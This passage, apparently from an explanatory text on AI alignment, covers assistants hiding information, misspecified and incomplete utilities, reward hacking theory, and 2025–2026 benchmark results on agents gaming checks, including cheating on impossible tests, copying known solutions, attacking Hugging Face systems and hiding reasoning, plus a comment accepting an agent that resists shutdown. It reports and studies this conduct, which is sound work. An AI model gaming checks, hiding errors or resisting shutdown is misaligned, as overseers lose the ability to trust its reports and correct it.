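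This reason disappears if the assistant can send messages freely and the human understands them, but Emmons and colleagues warn that real messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them. The interference also disappears under a definition that considers the assistant's whole policy, because someone who knows that the assistant removes only incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. Every assistance game has an optimal pair of strategies without interference under this definition.

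**The assistant needs to learn what the human wants.** The human is choosing between two computers with ordinary processors, and the assistant will later choose on the human's behalf between an ordinary computer and one with graphics processors. The assistant can make one of the current options look as if it has graphics processors and see which the human picks. The human may miss a slightly better processor, but the assistant learns about a stronger preference.

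The human could avoid this by using the real choice as a code, for example by picking the first computer to mean "I prefer graphics processors". The two would have to agree on the code in advance, and the human might have to accept the worse computer. If the human picks the option they like best instead, the assistant may have to interfere, even under the definition based on whole policies. If both sides can communicate freely, the human can state the preference, and the assistant no longer has this reason to interfere.

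**The human makes mistakes.** A user has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that reveals only which setting is better. A perfect reasoner would average 4 with either. A Boltzmann-rational human with β = 1 does slightly better with the summary:

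summary: 4 × 0.982 = 3.93

manual: ½ × 1 × 0.731 + ½ × 7 × 0.999 = 3.86

With the manual, the human can see when the choice matters little, and in those cases picks the worse setting 27% of the time. With the summary, every choice looks moderately important. Neither side has private information here, so better communication wouldn't help. This reason disappears if the human always chooses the option they expect to be best. It also depends on the Boltzmann model, and Emmons and colleagues did not test it on people.

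### Is interference a sign of bad goals?

When an assistant hides information, that is evidence about its goals, and the strength of the evidence depends on how often a helpful assistant would do the same in that situation. Suppose an assistant with bad goals would hide a fact half the time. Seeing it hidden multiplies the odds of bad goals by 50 if a helpful assistant would hide it 1% of the time, but doesn't change the odds if a helpful assistant would also hide it half the time.

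The conditions Emmons and colleagues identify help separate these cases. An assistant that shortens a list may be serving the user as well as it can if it has no other way to communicate, but one that can write "I removed six incompatible versions" has much less reason to remove them silently. Hiding an installation error is even more suspicious if the user needs to know about it and could easily understand it. But an agent trained with ordinary RLHF may hide errors because its judges never saw the failures, and a replacement trained on the same feedback would probably hide them too.

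A rule against all interference would prevent some deception, but it would also forbid the shortened list. Emmons and colleagues suggest instead that assistants could disclose when they interfere and let users override it. Disclosure works well for the list but not for the disguised computer, which helps only if the human believes the display. A designer might reasonably forbid that kind of interference even where it helps, because people who learn that their assistant sometimes shows them false options have reason to doubt the true ones.

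An assistant that wants the same outcome as its user may still hide the wrong amount. Emmons and colleagues simulated a human choosing among five products, each with one quality the human could see and another they could not. The assistant could see the second quality for two of the products and could hide any product from the human. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which made the choice for them. With a more competent human, hiding that many destroyed useful information. An assistant that underestimated its user would therefore hide too much.

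## What happens when the utilities themselves are wrong?

Suppose the designer of the water gate gets every probability right but enters −20 for contaminated water instead of −100. Suppose too that using the lamp now costs 3.3 points. The controller compares three plans:

| Plan | Value with −20 entered | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Release without looking | 4.0 | −12.0 |
| Use the lamp and release on green | 3.9 | 2.3 |
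| Hold without looking | 0 | 0 |

With the wrong figure, the lamp raises the expected utility from 4.0 to 7.2. That makes it worth 3.2, which is 0.1 less than it costs, so the controller leaves the lamp off and always opens the gate. The town then loses 12 points per decision instead of gaining 2.3, a difference of 14.3.

If the lamp were free, the same mistake would do no harm, because a controller with −20 entered would still release on green and hold on red. The whole loss arises because the controller no longer checks the lamp, so a designer who tested only its responses to the two colours would find nothing wrong.

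The designer can check in advance how accurate the harm figure has to be. For an entered harm of H, the lamp seems to be worth 0.18H − 0.4 when H is between about 2 and 40, and 7.6 − 0.02H when it is between 40 and 380. The lamp is therefore worth buying for any H between about 21 and 215, and the controller behaves correctly throughout that range. A figure below that range loses the town 14.3 points per decision, while one above it makes the controller hold back all the water, which loses only 2.3.

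### Telling wrong stakes from wrong probabilities

If the town council sees the controller open the gate without using the lamp, it can't tell from that choice alone whether the controller has the wrong utility or the wrong probability, because the calculation multiplies the two. With the wrong utility, contaminated water contributes 0.2 × −20 = −4. A controller with the correct utility that puts the probability of contamination at 0.04 gets the same result, 0.04 × −100 = −4. For that controller the lamp is worth 3.1, so it also leaves the lamp off and opens the gate. The first controller needs a new utility, while the second needs better data about the river.

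A different kind of choice can distinguish the two controllers. The council could offer each one a choice between 1 point if a laboratory finds the water contaminated and a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of 1 point. The controller with the wrong stakes chooses the bet on the laboratory result, because it assigns contamination a 20% probability. The other chooses the ticket. This test works only if a point is worth the same to the controller whether or not the water is contaminated, which the council has to assume.

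Programs that learn utilities from people's choices face the same ambiguity. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a person choosing between two cars, whose choice may depend on how well each car will age. A program that overlooks this may conclude that people want something for its own sake when they want it as a means to something else. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key, but an agent trained on people's comparisons of short clips climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

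Even a small mistake of this kind can be disastrous. In Van Roy's example, an agent waits in a common state worth 0, passes through a preparatory state worth −1, and reaches a goal worth a large amount, say 20, before returning to the common state. If the wait lasts 100 steps on average, a full cycle takes 102 steps and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 per step. If the designer instead scores the preparatory state at +1 because it leads to the goal, staying there earns 1 point per step, while going on to the goal averages only 0.21, so the agent stays. Its true average is then −1, the lowest possible. Any score above about 0.2 for the preparatory state would have the same effect.

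Van Roy describes a partial remedy that models people as judging each clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the position where it ends. The learner then estimates both quantities from people's choices.

### Outcomes that the designer leaves out

A designer can also omit an outcome. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a person who cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot a utility function that includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but all of them draw on a limited resource.

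In their example, a website ranks content, and its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers score only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, so overall utility is 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, overall utility rises to 20, when all four equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are each 7.07 and the other two are zero. The score rises throughout, so the designers can't tell from it when overall utility starts to fall.

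Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimisation converges to a state, every attribute omitted from its utility function ends up at its minimum. If one were higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resource to raise an attribute that the function includes.

This does not by itself make the result bad, since the gain may outweigh the loss. Their main theorem says when the loss must eventually win, and by as much as one likes. It has two conditions:

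- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than any level of utility one cares to name. Diminishing returns on each attribute, with some technical conditions, are enough for this.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. On the website, nothing falls below zero, so the damage has a limit.

The resource assumption is also strong, because it implies that every good competes with every other, when some goods increase together. A controller that scored only the town's drinking water might also protect the fish downstream by keeping the river clean, but it would harm the fish if it met its target by diverting most of the flow.

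### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Reward hacking occurs when an agent pursues a proxy at the expense of the outcome the proxy stands for. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) calls a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true utility. In the paper's example, a robot can clean three rooms of equal value. A proxy that rewards only two of the rooms is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms.

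The gate with a free lamp has four simple policies, with true values of 5.6 for releasing on green only, 0 for never releasing, −12 for always releasing and −17.6 for releasing on red only. Entering any value from 40 to 380 for the harm reverses none of these rankings. If the harm is entered as 20, always releasing ranks above never releasing, so that value is hackable.

Adding random policies changes the result. Suppose the designer enters −50, and the controller considers tossing a coin between "release on green" and "always release". It calculates the mixture's value as (6.6 − 2)/2 = 2.3, which is better than never releasing. The true value is (5.6 − 12)/2 = −3.2, which is worse than never releasing.

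Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can choose any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true utility does or give them all the same value. The same holds if the agent can choose only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones. But if the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

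The definition is strict, as the paper acknowledges, and a proxy can be hackable without an agent ever hacking it. For example, with −50 entered, the best policy is still to release on green, so a controller that finds the best policy does no harm. The misranked mixtures matter if training stops partway, and they matter more when the agent's methods are too complex for anyone to list.

#### Proxies that work only under ordinary behaviour

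*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a less demanding standard based on a reference policy, such as how people already do the task. A proxy is good if it correlates with the true utility in the situations this policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when an agent that optimises the proxy achieves lower true utility than the reference policy.

One test simulates a motorway where a few self-driving cars help to regulate the traffic. The true goal is to shorten everyone's journey, and the proxy is average speed. When the cars drive much as people do, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But cars trained on the proxy learned to block the on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway moving freely while the drivers behind the blockage waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp for good, so data on ordinary traffic would not have shown that the proxy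 could fail this way.

### The optimizer's curse

Errors in utilities do harm even if they average to zero. Suppose an agent compares three ways of purifying water, all truly worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. The agent chooses the method with the highest estimate. That estimate is +10 unless all three are too low, which happens one time in eight, so on average the agent expects 7.5 and gets 0.

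Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It grows with the number of options. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best-looking of three worthless options looks 0.85 standard deviations better than it is, and the best-looking of 30 looks about two standard deviations better. The effect is smaller when the true values are further apart, which was still the case after Smith and Winkler corrected an error in their simulations in 2007.

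The remedy is to treat each utility estimate as a sensor reading and combine it with a prior. Suppose true utilities vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of 3 whose error has a standard deviation of 2 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 2 whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5 shrinks only to 1.6. The agent should therefore choose the second option, whose original estimate is lower but more reliable. This correction requires a sound prior and accurate estimates of the error sizes, and it can't account for an outcome that every utility estimate omits.

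### Measuring things that nobody can observe

An engineer can test water in a laboratory, but no similar test exists for socioeconomic status, a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, describe these as unobservable theoretical constructs. A designer has to infer them through a measurement model, a set of assumptions linking each construct to things people can record.

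A widely used American system infers teachers' effectiveness from changes in their pupils' test scores. It assumes, among other things, that a pupil's score in a subject reflects only present and past teachers. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess defendants, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. An arrest depends on the police as well as the person. Suppose 30% of people in each of two districts reoffend, but the police arrest half of them in one district and a quarter in the other. The rearrest rates are then 15% and 7.5%, and a program trained on arrests would rate people in the first district as twice as risky.

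Even something as concrete as income can be measured wrongly. Britain's Universal Credit system added up a claimant's wages over one month. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so lose benefits they needed.

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish disputes about how to measure something from disputes about what it is. Data can help two people choose a measure of teacher effectiveness if they agree on what makes a teacher effective. But if one values exam results and the other values curiosity, they disagree about values, and Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should address such disagreements openly instead of hiding them in the mathematics. A designer who has chosen the wrong construct to measure can't fix that with a more accurate sensor.

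### How often current models game the check

Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that AI agents often satisfy a check without doing the task. How often this happens depends heavily on the test's design.

One design makes the task impossible, so that a model can pass only by cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) does this by altering the tests in programming problems so that no correct program can pass. The alterations need checking because they can break the test files. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) left out 54 of 348 tasks in one part of the benchmark and 66 of 348 in another for this reason. According to *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model cheated on 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when its instructions discouraged cheating.

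These tests show what a model does when it has no honest way to succeed. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) and *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) instead plant shortcuts in tasks that a model can attempt honestly. Prasad and colleagues gave seven agents three kinds of data-modelling task. The agents could see their scores on a public test but not on a hidden one. In one task, records from the same source appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up part of the answer instead of predicting it. The hidden test contained only records from new sources.

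Two language models judged each run, and on average they classified 57.1% as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% in the task with repeated sources, 72.5% in one with near-duplicate records, and 16.3% in a third, where the data contained no pattern and the honest response was to report that. In most runs that both judges classified as hacking, the agents showed some awareness of the problem.

An explicit warning against such shortcuts lowered the average rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Most of that drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment made no clear difference. The seven agents are no longer the newest. The judges also saw the hidden scores, so the large gap between public and hidden results in the runs they flagged does not independently confirm their judgments.

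Hidden tests can also miss cheating. *EvilGenie* (2025), which studies programming tasks, found incorrect solutions that passed every test, including the hidden ones.

Cheating can make a model's abilities hard to measure. The evaluation group METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The higher figure is beyond the range in which METR considers the test reliable.

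Cursor, which makes a programming tool, tested Claude Opus 4.8 in a standard setup, where it scored 91.2%, and in a stricter one, where it scored 82.0%. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that, on another benchmark, a model audited 731 of Opus 4.8's runs for Cursor and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution. Opus 4.8 might have solved some of those tasks without copying, so the fall in score is a better guide to how much access to the answers inflated the results.

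Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often. Cursor found that they generally do, except for GPT models, but results from a benchmark of long programming tasks showed the opposite. The methods of cheating, however, have become more elaborate. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests.

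Making tests harder to exploit reduces cheating, but developers can seldom block every way to cheat. Rogero warns that penalising a model for what it writes about cheating can teach it to hide its reasoning while it keeps cheating. Inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that exploiting the test is acceptable, has given better results. The model then isn't disobeying anyone when it exploits the test, and it seems less likely to learn other kinds of misconduct. Researchers don't fully understand why this works, and they have found that its protection is incomplete.

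### What the remedies cost

#### Uncertainty about the utilities

A designer can make the controller a value learner, like Dewey's, by giving it several candidate utilities instead of one figure. Suppose the lamp is broken, and the controller assigns 95% probability to a harm of 20 and 5% to a harm of 100. The average is 24, so release is worth 8 − 4.8 = 3.2. If the controller can ask the council first, it will release if the answer is 20, for a value of 4, and hold if the answer is 100, for a value of 0. Asking raises its expected utility from 3.2 to 3.8, so it should ask if the penalty for asking is less than 0.6 points.

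If nobody is there to answer, the controller opens the gate even though it is just as uncertain. *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* (michaelcohen, 2023) makes the general point that an agent that expects no more evidence about its utility function acts as if the average of the candidates were the true one. Uncertainty makes the agent cautious only while it expects to learn more, so it needs a good estimate of the true utility function before learning stops.

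In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah agrees but considers two other problems more serious. The designer can't guarantee that the true utility function is among the candidates, or that the agent will interpret its evidence about utilities correctly. Shah thinks that if both problems were solved, it would be fine for the agent to maximise its expected utility, even though it would then prevent people from shutting it down.

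#### Treating the stated utility as evidence

Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats the utility a designer chose as evidence of what they wanted in the setting they had in mind. Suppose the designer chose −20 while working on a river that was clean 99.9% of the time. There, −20 and −100 both lead the controller to release all the water without checking it, so the designer had no reason to notice that −20 was wrong. A controller that accounts for this should keep −100 as a possibility when it moves to a river that is clean 80% of the time.

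The method requires a list of candidate utilities, a record of the original setting and a model of how designers choose their figures. It can also make an agent too cautious, because the designer may not have considered almost everything in a new setting. If the designer had tested −20 on the dirtier river and carelessly kept it, the method would treat the mistake as strong evidence of what they wanted.

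#### Staying close to known behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much an agent improves on the reference policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The gains are in standard deviations under the reference policy, and r is the correlation between the proxy and the true utility. The quantity χ² measures how far the agent's behaviour departs from the reference policy. It is 0 if the agent and the reference policy visit the same situations equally often, and infinite if the agent does something the reference policy never does.

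Suppose r is 0.8, proxy scores follow a bell curve, and the agent uses the quantilisation described earlier, picking at random from the highest-scoring share of what people already do.

| Share the agent picks from | χ² | Average proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Top 20% | 4 | 1.40 | 0.25 |
| Top 10% | 9 | 1.76 | None |
| Top 1% | 99 | 2.67 | None |

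A more selective agent always gets a better proxy score, but beyond some level of selectivity, the true gain is no longer guaranteed to be positive. It may still be positive, since this limit describes the worst case.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents on the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. They penalised differences in the situations an agent reaches, whereas language-model developers usually penalise differences in the choice of each action. They did this because small changes in action can add up. For example, an agent that gives a diabetic patient slightly too little insulin each time eventually produces dangerous blood sugar levels. The table shows the true rewards, where higher (less negative) is better.

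| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Blood sugar (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, usual penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The χ² penalty prevented the collapse in all three settings. It achieved most of the possible improvement in two of them but only about a tenth in the pandemic simulation, which shows how much caution can limit improvement when the best policy is far from current practice. These figures use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward would have to guess that strength.

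Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a more direct limit, in which the robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. A suitable proxy then agrees exactly with the true utility, but the robot has to avoid affecting things that nobody listed for it.

#### Revising the utility function along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is for people to keep updating the proxy. In the website example, revenue and engagement were the right attributes to score until all four attributes reached 5. The designers should have stopped the system at that point. In general, people should score the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources each one uses, and change the list as the world changes.

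The guarantee holds only if the robot never wastes resources, changes the world slowly compared with how often people can respond, and doesn't interfere with their corrections. If the robot might sacrifice a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, the safest plan is to switch it off at once and gain nothing. People also have to know how much they value the attributes they haven't listed, at least well enough to tell when one starts to matter more.

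#### Settling for good enough

A satisficing agent accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set level, instead of looking for the best one. Suppose the gate controller, with −20 entered, picks at random among plans worth at least 3. Releasing without looking (4.0) and using the lamp (3.9) both qualify, so it chooses each half the time. Its average true utility is (−12 + 2.3)/2 = −4.85, which is better than the maximiser's −12 but worse than holding all the water back.

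With the correct figures, no plan reaches 3. If the designer lowers the level to 0, the controller divides its choices between holding and using the lamp, and averages 1.15 instead of 2.3. The right level therefore depends on the stakes, which the designer may have wrong. Satisficing doesn't rule out extreme plans either, because a plan that exploits an error in the utility function will usually score high enough to pass.
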